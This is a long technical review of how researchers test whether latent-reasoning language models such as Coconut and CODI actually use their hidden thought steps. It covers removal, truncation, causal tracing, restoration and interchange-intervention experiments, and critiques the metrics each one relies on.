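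On graph-hopping, removing the thoughts barely changed accuracy. Coconut's fell from 98.0% to 97.8%, and CODI's stayed at 80.0%. Only one of Coconut's 500 answers changed between right and wrong, so its small net change did not come from gains and losses cancelling out.

On arithmetic, the thoughts appeared to matter a great deal. Coconut fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, and CODI from 41.8% to 25.6%. Coconut solved 391 of the 1,319 problems only with its thoughts and 21 only without them. For CODI the counts were 297 and 72, so the thoughts also cost it some problems that it could otherwise solve. (CODI's counts come from a paired comparison that puts its accuracy without thoughts slightly lower, at 24.8%.)

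### The pause-token and curriculum controls

Coconut's latent thoughts give the model both a chain of states, each feeding into the next, and six extra positions at which to compute. A fall in accuracy when the thoughts are removed therefore does not show which of these the model was missing. Aswal and colleagues trained two comparison models to help separate the two effects.

The first uses pause tokens instead of feeding the model's last hidden state back as input. It keeps Coconut's input format and training stages, but the input at each thought position is a learned vector that is identical for every problem. The model can still compute at these positions, because each one passes through all the layers and can attend to the prompt.

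The second experiment keeps the feedback loop but perturbs the curriculum. Coconut normally trains on its stages in order. The perturbed version trains on the scheduled stage 70% of the time and on some other stage 30% of the time. If it behaves differently from ordinary Coconut, the feedback loop alone cannot explain Coconut's behaviour.

Accuracy on GPT-2 was as follows:

| Model | Graph-hopping, thoughts kept | Graph-hopping, thoughts removed | Arithmetic, thoughts kept | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
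|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Perturbed curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |

On graph-hopping, the pause-token model does nearly as well as Coconut, and removing its extra positions does not lower its accuracy. High accuracy on this task therefore requires neither feedback nor extra computation between the question and the answer.

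On arithmetic, removing the latent steps lowered the pause-token model's accuracy by only five points with GPT-2. With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, its accuracy fell from 26.8% to 3.9%, while Coconut's fell from 33.2% to 12.1%. The pause-token model lost a larger share of its accuracy than Coconut even though it has no feedback loop, so a large drop after removal does not prove that a model was reasoning by passing latent thoughts from one step to the next.

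Comparing the two models with their thoughts in place is a better way to judge the feedback. Coconut was ahead by 9.3 points on GPT-2 and 6.4 points on Llama. Both models had the same curriculum and the same positions available, so the feedback probably accounts for much of the difference.

The perturbed model's arithmetic result is the strangest in the table, because its accuracy rose by 8.3 points when its thoughts were removed. It solved 184 problems only without thoughts and 74 only with them, so at face value the thoughts did more harm than good.

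Another explanation is that the model went back to reasoning in writing. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* reports that when ordinary Coconut gets fewer thoughts than usual, it often answers without writing out the missing steps, even though its early training taught it to. A version that kept training on examples from earlier stages did write them out. The perturbed curriculum also keeps returning to earlier stages, so the model trained on it may have learned to write out missing steps too.

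The scores fit this explanation. Without thoughts, the perturbed model reached 39.1% on GPT-2, close to the 41.9% of a model trained to write its reasoning. On Llama it reached 49.4%, compared with 53.3% for written reasoning. If this is what happened, the experiment replaced latent reasoning with written reasoning and never tested the model without reasoning. The link between the two papers is an inference, but reading the model's output would be an easy way to check it.

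The direction of the effect also changed with the base model. On Llama, removing the thoughts lowered the perturbed model's accuracy slightly, from 51.7% to 49.4%. On graph-hopping, removing them lowered GPT-2's accuracy from 96.0% to 91.8% but did not lower Llama's. Whether removing the thoughts lowers accuracy therefore depends on the task, the base model, the order of the training examples and the latent reasoning method.

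### Stopping the reasoning early

Truncation falls between removing one step and removing them all. Li and colleagues used this design to find when a correct answer first becomes available. For problem i, they define k_i as the smallest number of steps after which the decoded answer is correct. They then plot the share of problems solved by step k:

S(k) = (1/N) Σ_i 1[k_i ≤ k]

On CommonsenseQA, S(k) typically rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off. On GSM8K it often kept rising, in several cases up to the sixth step. With stronger base models, S(k) started higher and levelled off sooner. The shape of the curve did not reliably distinguish Coconut from CODI.

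These curves need careful reading because S(k) is cumulative. If a model is right after two steps and wrong after every later one, the problem still counts as solved at step six. S(k) therefore can never fall as k increases, and S(6) can be higher than the model's actual accuracy with six steps.

Lucky guesses also accumulate over successive stops. If a model chose independently at random among five options at each stop, the share of problems with at least one correct guess after k stops would be 1 − 0.8^k, or 20% after one stop, 49% after three and 74% after six. This curve rises quickly and then flattens, much like the ones for CommonsenseQA. Real answers at successive steps are closely related, so the true effect must be smaller, but it could account for part of the early rise. Lucky guesses should matter much less on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number.

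Plotting the accuracy at each stopping point avoids both problems. Researchers did this for a CODI model built on a one-billion-parameter Llama and trained to use six iterations of its feedback loop. They tested it on 1,000 problems made from 20 templates, such as one in which a team recruits some new members and then each member recruits a few more. Accuracy rose sharply to its peak at the fifth iteration and fell at the sixth, a drop that a cumulative curve could not have shown. All of these problems had the same structure, with two intermediate results before the answer, so five iterations may not be the best number for other problems.

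*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* uses a version of truncation called drop@k, which keeps the first k latent vectors and removes the rest. It measures how often answers change instead of how often they are correct. With every vector removed (drop@0), 10.7% of answers flipped, and the log-probability of the target answer fell by 0.15 on average. With only the first vector kept (drop@1), 8.7% flipped and the log-probability fell by 0.12. The flip rate continued to fall as k increased.

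The figures only weakly support the paper's conclusion that the early vectors are critical. Almost nine in ten answers stayed the same with no latent vectors, and a fall of 0.15 in log-probability reduces a probability of 0.60 only to about 0.52. Keeping the first vector lowered the share of answers that changed by just two percentage points, so most of the effect remained.

The design also can't isolate the early vectors. Every non-empty truncated sequence contains the first vector, so no condition removes it while keeping the later ones. Showing that an early vector is critical would require intervening on that vector alone, like the zeroing experiment above.

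### When an answer becomes readable

Truncation shows when researchers can get an answer out of the model, but not whether the model needs a particular step. Suppose a model can answer correctly after three thoughts. In a full run of six, it still produces the remaining thoughts and computes its answer with all six in context. If thought five is overwritten with zeros, the model may well answer incorrectly, even though it would have been right had it stopped after thought three.

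A model may be unable to answer until its fifth latent step and still not need its second, because it can recover that step's intermediate result from the prompt. Accuracy would be low with truncation after two steps and high with truncation after five, but zeroing the second step would not change the model's accuracy.

Li and colleagues make a related distinction between an available answer and a stable one. They suggest that later steps may consolidate an answer the model has already found, which would explain why zeroing a late step can still change it. This interpretation is reasonable, but the zeroing results do not confirm it, because a zero vector in a late position might disrupt a model that had already finished its computation.

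Truncation can also disrupt the model. A model trained with exactly six thoughts has had little or no recent training in answering after two. If it does badly after two, the information it needs may be missing, or the information may be present but the model may not be trained to answer at that point. This problem is worst when no thoughts remain.

### Unfamiliar format or missing reasoning

Coconut's arithmetic results illustrate the difficulty. With its thoughts removed, Coconut solved 7.7% of the problems, while the GPT-2 model that Hao and colleagues trained to answer immediately solved 16.5%. If removing the thoughts took away only what they contributed, the two models should have scored about the same.

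The two results come from different training runs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Coconut lost about 9 of the 28 points because it had to answer in a way it was not trained to. The remaining 19 points are a better guide to what latent reasoning added, though they also include any benefit Coconut gained from training on written solutions.

The effect of training on written reasoning is a particular concern with CODI, because the same weights learn both to produce latent thoughts and to write out the reasoning. If CODI beats a separate model trained only on questions and answers, the gain may come from the written examples rather than the latent thoughts.

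A fairer baseline is a single model trained to answer both with and without latent thoughts. Researchers trained a CODI model based on Llama to answer directly, use latent thoughts or write out its reasoning, depending on a marker placed after the question. The three modes share the same weights, so the direct mode benefits from the written examples as much as the latent mode does. Answering directly is also no longer unfamiliar to the model, because it was part of the training.

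| Test set | Direct answer | Latent reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.72% | 41.60% | 42.10% |
| SVAMP | 45.77% | 48.50% | 48.50% |
| MultiArith | 67.78% | 83.33% | 80.37% |
| CommonsenseQA | 67.19% | 66.94% | 64.78% |

On GSM8K, latent reasoning was only 4.88 points better than answering directly, and the model kept 88% of its accuracy without any thoughts. In the experiment by Aswal and colleagues, CODI on a Llama model of the same size kept only 53%, falling from 44.6% to 23.5%. The two models had different training data, but much of the difference would be expected if a lack of practice at answering without thoughts made the thoughts look more important than they were.

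The gain from latent reasoning varies by dataset. It was small on GSM8K, but on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic word problems, latent reasoning was 15.55 points better than a direct answer. On CommonsenseQA it made no real difference. These results fit the broader pattern in which thoughts help with some calculations but do little for general-knowledge questions.

The three-mode comparison may underestimate how much the thoughts improve accuracy in a CODI model without a direct mode. Practice at answering directly may have taught this model to do more of the work while reading the question, which would leave less for the thoughts to do in latent mode. In that case, 4.88 points is a fair estimate for this model only. The comparison also cannot show whether the model solves the same problem differently in the two modes, because it measures only accuracy.

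Another way around the format problem is to keep the thoughts but remove what is specific to the problem. Aswal and colleagues did this by replacing each thought with the mean for its step, calculated from the training problems. In the GPT-2 models, this edit damaged arithmetic performance more than any other they tried, but it did little harm to Coconut and CODI on graph-hopping. Because the edit leaves the format unchanged, the arithmetic result is better evidence than results from deletion that the thoughts carry information about the individual problem.

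Their control for the size of the edit was less convincing. They added random noise to the thoughts and accuracy held, but they scaled the noise to match a smaller change than replacing a thought with its step mean. The variances they report imply that the replacement moves a thought about 1.7 times as far as the noise does in Coconut, and about 4 times as far in CODI. Some of the drop in accuracy could therefore still come from the size of the edit.

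### The argument that models bypass their latent steps

*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* argues that latent reasoning models often take shortcuts and reach high accuracy without relying on their latent steps. It compares Coconut and CODI with two methods that give the latent steps more specific training targets. SIM-CoT trains each latent step so that a decoder can use it to reconstruct the matching written step. CoLaR trains each latent step to match an average over several tokens of the written reasoning.

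Part of the evidence comes from varying the number of latent steps, including to zero. On ProsQA, the accuracy of every method except CoLaR hardly changed, even with no latent steps. Without latent steps, CODI with a Llama model still solved around 30% of GSM8K problems, compared with about 56% normally. CoLaR's accuracy fell to nearly zero on GSM8K and to about 50% on ProsQA, which is the accuracy expected from guessing randomly between the two options.

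The paper attributes this difference to supervision. When training specifies what each latent vector should contain, the model is less able to bypass it. But the amount of supervision cannot be the whole explanation, because SIM-CoT also has strong supervision and did about as well on ProsQA without its latent steps as with them.

CoLaR's dependence on its latent steps also did not make it better at reasoning. With the Llama model, it solved 25% of the GSM8K problems with its latent reasoning intact, fewer than CODI solved with no latent steps. A large drop after removal shows that a model has few other ways to reach the answer, which is not necessarily a strength.

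The paper's noise experiment, which disturbs only the last latent input before the answer, is harder to interpret. The noise vector's norm is more than 100 times that of the input. Coconut's accuracy on ProsQA with Llama stayed at 99.4%, which agrees with the zero-step result. On GSM8K, every method lost accuracy. The methods that kept some accuracy may have been using earlier thoughts, which the noise did not change, so not all of their remaining accuracy is evidence of a shortcut.

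Very low scores on ProsQA also suggest a problem with the noise. A model that had lost all information about the problem but still gave one of the two options would be right about half the time. CoLaR's scores under noise, 61% with Llama and 47% with GPT-2, roughly fit this. The Llama model with written reasoning scored 0.4%, which is so far below chance that it suggests the model had stopped giving valid answers. Its score is therefore weak evidence of what information it had been using.

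The same applies to the paper's proposed remedy, a version of Coconut that kept reusing examples from earlier training stages and, in the early stages, learned to predict only the next reasoning step. On ProsQA this model scored 93.6% normally and 4.4% under noise. With either change alone, accuracy under noise stayed above 93%. According to the paper, the collapse is a sign that the shortcut had gone. Combining the changes clearly made the model more sensitive to the thoughts, but 4.4% is again far below chance, so some of the collapse must come from disruption. Replacing the thoughts with those from another problem would better test whether the model now uses their content.

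The case for a shortcut is strong on ProsQA, where two groups of researchers found that several models did just as well with no latent steps. On GSM8K, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that models can solve a sizeable share of the problems without their thoughts. They may still use the thoughts on those problems when they have them. Aswal and colleagues point out that a model may have several routes to the same answer and fall back on another when one is removed. They therefore also ran the experiment in the other direction, restoring thoughts to a model given the wrong problem.

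## Experiments that restore latent steps to a corrupted run

Restoration experiments reverse the removal design by starting from a corrupted run, in which the model lacks the information it needs. Researchers copy in a latent state from the original, clean run and measure how much of the clean behaviour returns. This tests whether the state is sufficient for the behaviour, while removal tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

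### Why removal and restoration disagree

Interpretability researchers describe the two cases from the first section as logic circuits. When the answer is the sum of numbers held in two steps, the model needs both steps, which makes an AND circuit. When two steps hold copies of the same number, either one is enough, which makes an OR circuit. Removing one step at a time therefore detects the steps of an AND circuit but misses those of an OR circuit, and restoring one at a time does the reverse.

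*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a case in which the steps' contributions sum. If each of two steps adds two points to the correct answer's score, removing one lowers the score from four to two. With both removed, restoring one raises it from zero to two.

| How the steps combine | Remove one step from a clean run | Restore one step to a corrupted run |
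|---|---|---|
| AND | Answer lost | No change |
| OR | No change | Answer returns |
| Additive | Answer weakened | Answer partly returns |

Chen and colleagues use this pattern to sort the connections inside a model. Connections that matter only under removal belong to AND circuits, those that matter only under restoration belong to OR circuits, and those that matter under both are additive. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses the same procedure, which misclassifies some additive connections if one test is more sensitive than the other. This is a problem for latent reasoning, where researchers have often measured removal by accuracy and restoration by KL divergence.

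Restoration is also biased towards states late in the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Removing the output of either component breaks the prediction. Restoring the neuron's output alone recovers the prediction, even though the attention head still has the wrong input, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution.

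A restored latent step carries the results of everything before it in the clean run. If restoring the sixth step brings back the answer, the model may have computed it at that step, at an earlier one, or while processing the question.

### Causal tracing, step by step

Aswal and colleagues adapted causal tracing, a method that Meng and colleagues developed in 2022 to find where a language model recalls facts. The procedure has five steps:

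1. Run the model on a test problem and save the residual stream at each layer and position.
2. Choose a partner prompt, which is another problem from the same dataset with a different answer, and run the model on it. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the partner prompt again, but at one site (one layer at one position) replace the residual stream with the value from the clean run. This is the patched run.
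4. In all three runs, generate the answer by taking the most probable token each time, and record the probabilities of all possible tokens.
5. Compute the KL divergence of the corrupted and patched runs from the clean run at each token, and average it over the answer. The average leaves out fixed wording such as "The answer is:".

The score, which the paper calls the indirect effect, is the recovery score from the first section, so 1 means full restoration and 0 means none.

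Aswal and colleagues tried restoring each position at every layer and reported the best layer for each position. They also restored groups of positions at once, including all the prompt positions and all the thoughts.

The target is the model's original answer, whether or not it was correct. Coconut on GPT-2 solves only 35.7% of the arithmetic problems, so most of the target answers are wrong. A high score shows that the restored states control the output, but not that they help the model solve problems.

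### Graph-hopping: almost nothing returns

Aswal and colleagues found that restoring the thoughts brought back almost nothing on graph-hopping. In the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the partner prompt produced a divergence of 15.320. Restoring all the thoughts reduced it only to 14.205, while restoring the whole prompt reduced it to 1.554.

Removing the thoughts had not lowered Coconut's accuracy on this task either. Removal should have revealed an AND circuit and restoration an OR circuit, so the two results together are better evidence than either alone that Coconut solves these problems from the prompt. However, Aswal and colleagues found small effects at the thought positions when they restored only a layer's attention output, which they take as a sign that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree.

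The result for the model with the perturbed curriculum is harder to explain. Removing its thoughts had lowered its accuracy by 4.2 points, yet restoring them reduced the divergence by only about 2%. Aswal and colleagues suggest that averaging over the whole dataset may hide an effect confined to a few problems. An AND circuit would produce the same result if the thoughts were useful only in combination with the right prompt. This model solved 32 problems only with its thoughts, so repeating the restoration on those problems would show whether averaging hid the effect.

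### Arithmetic: thoughts restore more together than alone

Restoring the thoughts had a clear effect on arithmetic. The table gives the average divergence that remained in the GPT-2 models after each edit and, in brackets, the recovery calculated from these averages.

| Model | Corrupted run | Best single thought restored | All thoughts restored | Whole prompt restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 10.157 | 6.071 (40%) | 3.165 (69%) | 4.877 (52%) |
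| Perturbed curriculum | 7.860 | 5.005 (36%) | 2.812 (64%) | 3.921 (50%) |
| CODI | 10.542 | 8.105 (23%) | 5.449 (48%) | 4.194 (60%) |
| Pause tokens | 11.736 | 9.955 (15%) | 6.745 (43%) | 5.361 (54%) |

Aswal and colleagues report that restoring all the thoughts together gave the strongest recovery in Coconut, its perturbed variant and CODI. The averages support this for the two Coconut models, but for CODI, restoring the whole prompt worked better. The paper's claim refers to plots of recovery at every layer, so restoring the thoughts may work better at many layers in CODI, even though restoring the prompt does better at its best layer.

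In Coconut, restoring any one of the first three thoughts recovered between 38% and 40%, while restoring the sixth recovered only 7%. Aswal and colleagues nevertheless describe the effects of single thoughts as small. The six single scores add up to about 180%, far more than the 69% from restoring all six together, so the thoughts' effects must partly overlap.

The pause-token model has no feedback loop, yet restoring its extra positions recovered 43%, almost as much as in CODI. Recovery therefore does not prove that a model reasons by passing thoughts from one step to the next, and neither does a drop after removal.

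The whole-prompt scores are surprisingly low. If the model recomputes everything after the edit, restoring every prompt position in the lowest layers should bring back nearly all of the clean behaviour, because it is almost the same as giving the model the clean problem. The two problems may differ in length, so that the restored states don't line up with the new positions. Alternatively, the patched run may keep thoughts already computed from the partner prompt. In that case, restoring an early thought could not change the inputs to later ones, and that thought's score would be closer to a direct effect than a total effect.

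### The same test on Llama

Aswal and colleagues repeat the experiment in an appendix with models built on a one-billion-parameter Llama. On graph-hopping, the thoughts again restored little. Some of Coconut's scores were negative, meaning the restored thoughts moved the output further from the clean run. The researchers suggest the thoughts might be harming the model's reasoning, but a mismatch between the clean thoughts and the different prompt could also explain the negative scores.

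The arithmetic results differ more from those for GPT-2. These are the recoveries calculated from the average divergences:

| Model | All thoughts restored | Whole prompt restored | Closing marker restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 20% | 49% | 73% |
| Perturbed curriculum | 14% | 31% | 74% |
| CODI | 29% | 55% | 8% |
| Pause tokens | 47% | 64% | 88% |

Restoring all the thoughts was not the strongest edit in any of these models. The appendix text calls the effect negligible in every model except CODI, but on average the pause-token model recovered more than CODI. The claim that thoughts can outweigh a wrong prompt therefore rests mainly on the two Coconut models built on GPT-2. Aswal and colleagues link Coconut's weaker result to earlier evidence that its training method helps less on Llama.

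The last column shows that restoration favours late states. Restoring the closing marker, the token that ends the latent reasoning, worked best in the later layers. By then, three of the models have apparently gathered most of what they need for the answer at that position, so the patch copies over a nearly finished result. Coconut's 73% recovery there is therefore very weak evidence of where it did the calculation.

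### How much of the answer a score represents

It is easy to read too much into the recovery score because KL divergence is logarithmic. When the clean run is almost certain of a token, the divergence is roughly the negative logarithm of that token's probability in the other run. A divergence of 10.157 corresponds to a probability of about 0.004%, and a divergence of 3.165 to about 4%. Coconut's 69% recovery could therefore leave the original answer very unlikely.

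The average could also come from a mixture, with some problems fully restored and others not at all. The appendix includes paired counts, apparently of the problems on which only one of two edits scored above 0.5. For Coconut on GPT-2, only restoring all the thoughts succeeded on 372 problems, and only restoring the whole prompt succeeded on 136. For CODI, the counts were 164 and 454. Recovery therefore varied from problem to problem, and in CODI restoring the prompt succeeded more often.

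A patch can even score well by making the model spread its probability over many answers. Suppose the clean run gives the answer 24 a probability of 1, while the corrupted run strongly favors the partner's answer and gives 24 a probability of only 0.0001. The divergence is about 9.2. The clean thoughts then conflict with the partner prompt, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 numbers, including 24. The probability of 24 rises to 0.01 and the divergence falls to 4.6, for a score of 0.5, even though the patched model favors 24 no more than the other 99 numbers.

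Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this effect for the logit difference, which compares the model's scores for the right and wrong answers. KL divergence partly protects against it, because a model damaged enough to spread its probability evenly over GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would have a divergence of 10.8. It protects less well against confusion among plausible numbers. Restoring thoughts from a third, unrelated problem would be a good control. If they raised the score as much as the clean thoughts, the recovery would be due to confusion.

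The partner prompt also makes redundancy harder to detect. In the simplest OR circuit, the corrupted run has only lost both copies of the number. A partner prompt fills the other routes with information that supports a different answer. A restored thought must outweigh that information, so it may fail to recover the original answer even if it would have been enough without the conflicting information.

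### Averaging the numbers out of the prompt

The study that truncated CODI's reasoning on templated word problems avoided a competing answer by removing the numbers from the prompt. In one version of the team template, a team starts with 3 members, recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 more people. The model has to compute 3 + 5 = 8, then 8 × 2 = 16, then 8 + 16 = 24.

For each template, the researchers generated 50 versions with different numbers and averaged the model's internal states on the prompt across them. The averaged states keep the problem's structure but blur the particular numbers. With these averaged states, the model almost never answered correctly, compared with about 55% of the time normally.

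They then inserted latent vectors from one of three sources:

| Latent vectors inserted | Accuracy with the averaged prompt |
|---|---|
| The original vectors for the problem | About 20% |
| Averages over other prompts with the same intermediate values | About 20% |
| Averages over prompts with different intermediate values | No recovery |

The vectors with different values serve as a control. If the model had only needed typical latent vectors for arithmetic problems, these should have helped too. Because the averages with the same values worked about as well as the original vectors, most of what the original vectors restored probably came from the intermediate values and not from other details of the problem. The same researchers also swapped in vectors with matching values while leaving the prompt intact.

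Another possible explanation, at least for the team template, is that the restored vectors may have carried the final answer itself. Any two versions with the same intermediate values also have the same final answer, since 8 and 16 always add up to 24. This explanation is less likely because decoding the latent vectors into tokens did not reveal the final answer, and the written reasoning used in training left out the last step. However, decoding can miss information, so combining vectors from templates with different final operations would be a stronger test.

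The test also restored the latent vectors as a set, so it supports the claim that together they can supply the numbers the model needs, but it doesn't show that any one of them is sufficient.

### What "sufficient" means here

In the averaged-prompt test, the latent vectors were sufficient when the model still had the template, which identified the kind of problem, and all its later layers worked normally. The vectors supplied the missing numbers, but the prompt may have supplied the operations. The experiment gives no evidence that the vectors would produce the right answer without a prompt or with a prompt about something else.

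The partner-prompt test has similar conditions. The partner is another problem from the same dataset, with the same answer format and number of thoughts, so restoring a thought that holds something both problems share, such as the fact that the answer should be a number, will have no visible effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda note that restoration tends to be insensitive, and recommend compensating by changing as little as possible between the prompts. Two arbitrary GSM8K problems can differ in their numbers, operations and number of steps. Restoring a single thought that carries one useful number may fail to restore the answer because so much else is still wrong. A low score for a single thought is therefore weaker evidence that the thought is unimportant than it would be if the problems differed in only one number.

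Partial recovery is compatible with several explanations. In the averaged-prompt test, about 35 of the 55 percentage points did not return:

- The model may calculate part of the answer while reading the question. The researchers found signs of this when they examined its states on the prompt, and averaging the numbers would remove that contribution.
- The model may need the latent vectors and the numbers in the prompt together, as in an AND circuit.
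- The averaged prompt may be an off-distribution state that makes it harder for the model to use good latent vectors.
- The vectors may have made the correct answer more likely on most problems without always making it the most likely answer. Accuracy counts only the problems that cross that line.

Recording the log-probability of the correct answer for each problem would test the last explanation. To check for damage from averaging, researchers could replace the averaged prompt with a real one that differs from the original only in its numbers, although this would bring back a competing answer. Distinguishing an AND circuit from a calculation made entirely in the prompt requires a further condition that keeps the numbers in the prompt but replaces the latent vectors with ones that don't encode them. If accuracy stays high, the prompt alone is enough. If it falls well below 55%, the model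 probably needs both the prompt and the latent vectors, unless the replacement vectors disrupt it.

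## Swaps that test a hypothesized algorithm

Restoring a latent step can at best bring back an answer the model has already given. A harder test is to predict a new answer. Researchers write down the algorithm they think the model follows, replace one intermediate value in the model's run on a base problem with the value from a donor problem, and calculate what the algorithm would answer after the same change. The predicted answer differs from the answers to both problems. If the model gives it, disruption is an unlikely explanation, because a disrupted model could have given any number.

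### Causal abstraction

These tests are based on causal abstraction, a theory of when a short algorithm correctly describes a larger causal system. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits Atticus Geiger and colleagues with a series of papers that turned the theory into tests for neural networks. A network has thousands or millions of internal variables, while an algorithm such as "add, multiply, add" has three. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every change to one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect on the answer as the matching change inside the network.

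A test of one variable goes as follows:

1. State the algorithm as a list of named variables, each computed from earlier ones.
2. Choose the place in the network that should hold the variable, such as the third latent step. This mapping is the alignment.
3. Run the model on the donor problem and save its state at that place.
4. Run the model on the base problem, insert the donor's state, and let the model recompute everything that follows.
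5. Make the same change in the algorithm, by giving the variable its donor value and recomputing the rest. The result is the predicted answer, which *MIB* calls the counterfactual label.
6. Compare the model's answer with the prediction.

Steps 3 and 4 make up an interchange intervention. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines an algorithm's faithfulness relative to a particular alignment. A failed test can therefore mean either that the algorithm is wrong or that researchers looked for the variable in the wrong place.

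Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps in which the two answers agree:

IIA = (1/N) Σ_i 1[M(b_i; h_t := h_t(d_i)) = A(b_i; V := V(d_i))]

Here b_i and d_i are the base and donor problems, M is the model, A is the algorithm, and V is the variable aligned with latent step h_t. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses this score to measure faithfulness.

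The score depends heavily on which swaps researchers include. Suppose that in 40 of 100 swaps the donor has the same value as the base. The algorithm predicts no change in those 40, so a model that solves the base problems but whose answers don't depend on the state still scores 40%. Counting only swaps that should change the answer gives a better measure. The model's ordinary mistakes also lower the score. Even after a perfect swap, a model that solves 55% of problems will often get the rest of the calculation wrong.

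### A worked swap

Take the team problem from the previous section. A team starts with X members, recruits Y more, and then each member recruits Z people. One algorithm for the final size is:

a = X + Y
b = a × Z
y = a + b

The base problem again uses the numbers 3, 5 and 2, so a = 8, b = 16 and y = 24. The donor uses 1, 4 and 3, so a = 5, b = 15 and y = 20.

Suppose researchers replace the state that should hold a, changing its value from 8 to 5. If the model recomputes everything from the new value, the product becomes 5 × 2 = 10 and the answer becomes 5 + 10 = 15. If the model uses the new value only for the product and takes the 8 in the final sum from the prompt, the answer becomes 8 + 10 = 18.

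If researchers replace the state that should hold b, the first value stays at 8 and the answer becomes 8 + 15 = 23.

The algorithms that predict 15 and 18 both give 24 on the original problem and agree on every other unedited problem. We can distinguish them with a single swap, but not by measuring accuracy.

### Choosing the donor

The prediction of 15 has a flaw, because 15 is also the donor's second intermediate value. The donor's state might already contain a trace of 5 × 3 = 15, and the model might simply print it. The output would then match the prediction even if the model didn't follow the hypothesized algorithm. The two values coincide whenever the donor's multiplier is one larger than the base's.

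If the base and donor problems have the same multiplier, a model that copied the donor's final answer would also pass the test. With the donor 1, 4, 2, for example, the recomputed answer and the donor's final answer are both 15. The table shows what each explanation predicts when researchers replace the first value in the base problem.

| What the model does | Donor 1, 4, 3 | Donor 1, 4, 2 | Donor 2, 6, 3 | Donor 1, 4, 4 |
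|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputes everything from the new value | 15 | 15 | 24 | 15 |
| Takes the 8 in the final sum from the prompt | 18 | 18 | 24 | 18 |
| Takes the product, 16, from the prompt | 21 | 21 | 24 | 21 |
| Prints the donor's second value | 15 | 10 | 24 | 20 |
| Prints the donor's final answer | 20 | 15 | 32 | 25 |
| Ignores the replaced state | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Only the last donor separates all six explanations. The donor 2, 6, 3 is nearly useless for testing the first value because its first value is also 8. It is no better for testing the second value, because the algorithm then predicts 8 + 24 = 32, which is also the donor's final answer.

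When the numbers are small, rival explanations often predict the same answer. Researchers should therefore list the explanations first, calculate what each one predicts for every donor, and discard donors for which two predictions match. They should also report how many answers matched none of the predictions, since that count measures how much the swap disrupted the model.

### Variables that occupy part of a vector

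A latent step may hold an intermediate value together with other information, such as a signal that the reasoning should continue. Replacing the whole vector moves all of it. A distributed interchange intervention moves only part. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines it, researchers apply a reversible transformation to the state, swap some of the new coordinates, and then undo the transformation. When the transformation is a rotation, the edit is

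h_new = h_base + QQᵀ(h_donor − h_base)

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace holding the variable.

Suppose a two-dimensional state encodes one value as the sum of its coordinates and an unrelated value as their difference. The base state is (3, 1) and the donor state is (2, 6). Moving the base state along the diagonal to match the donor's sum of 8 gives (5, 3), which keeps the base's difference of 2. Swapping a single coordinate would give a sum of 3 or 9 instead of 8.

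Researchers rarely know the subspace in advance. In distributed alignment search, they keep the model's weights fixed and train Q until the edited model gives the answers the algorithm predicts. *Interpretability at Scale* used this method on the language model Alpaca, and Asiaee credits that work with making interchange interventions practical beyond small, controlled settings.

Because the training rewards subspaces that produce the predicted answers, the search may find one that does so through a pathway the model does not normally use, as in the small network that Grant and colleagues built. Testing Q on new problems guards against a chance fit, but such a pathway could work on new problems too.

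### Moving intermediate values in CODI

The study that introduced the templated word problems also swapped values in the same CODI model, using 10 number combinations per template. Decoding the latent vectors into tokens revealed the first intermediate value in the third vector and the second value in the fifth.

They then replaced one vector at a time with the average vector from other prompts with the same intermediate values, the average vector from prompts with different values, or a random vector.

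Different-value averages clearly lowered accuracy at the third and fifth vectors, but same-value averages left it unchanged. Neither kind of average had any effect at the other vectors. Random vectors in the last two positions did not lower accuracy either.

The two averages have to be interpreted together. A same-value patch would leave the answer unchanged if the vector holds the value, but also if the model never uses the vector. The fall after a different-value patch rules out the second possibility. Disruption could also explain the fall, but then same-value averages should have done similar damage, since they are the same kind of vector.

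These results show that the model needs a vector with the right value, but not what it does with a wrong one, because accuracy measures only whether the answer is correct. For the fifth vector, the researchers therefore calculated the answer expected from each new value and counted how often the model gave it. In the team problem, for example, replacing 16 with 15 should produce 23.

The unedited model almost never gave the expected answer. Three kinds of patch made it much more frequent:

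- an average over prompts from the same template
- an average over prompts from other templates
- a patch of both the latent vector and the residual stream at every layer of the fifth position

A random vector in the same place produced the expected answer far less often, so the model was calculating with the inserted number on at least some problems.

The averages also make it less likely that the model was copying a finished answer. The researchers grouped donors only by their second value. In the team template, a second value of 16 can come from 8 × 2, which leads to a final answer of 24, or from 4 × 4, which leads to 20. An average over such donors therefore mixes different final answers instead of providing one to copy.

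The researchers describe the rate of expected answers as "not very high" and point out that the prompt still supported the original answer. The third patch addresses another possible reason for this, that cached keys and values at the fifth position preserved the old number. But it left the earlier positions unchanged, so the model could have recovered the original values from them or from the prompt.

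They did not report the same count for the third vector. The evidence that it holds the first value comes from the decoding and the changes in accuracy, so it is still unknown whether the model would answer 15 or 18 in the worked example.

### Alternating storage and computation

*Scratchpad Thinking*, a 2025 study of CODI on GPT-2, proposes a more general account in which even-numbered latent steps store numerical information and odd-numbered steps operate on it.

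The evidence comes partly from decoding and attention patterns and partly from interventions. When the researchers changed features that represent numbers, performance fell most at the storage steps. When they forced the model to answer early, its accuracy jumped after the computation steps.

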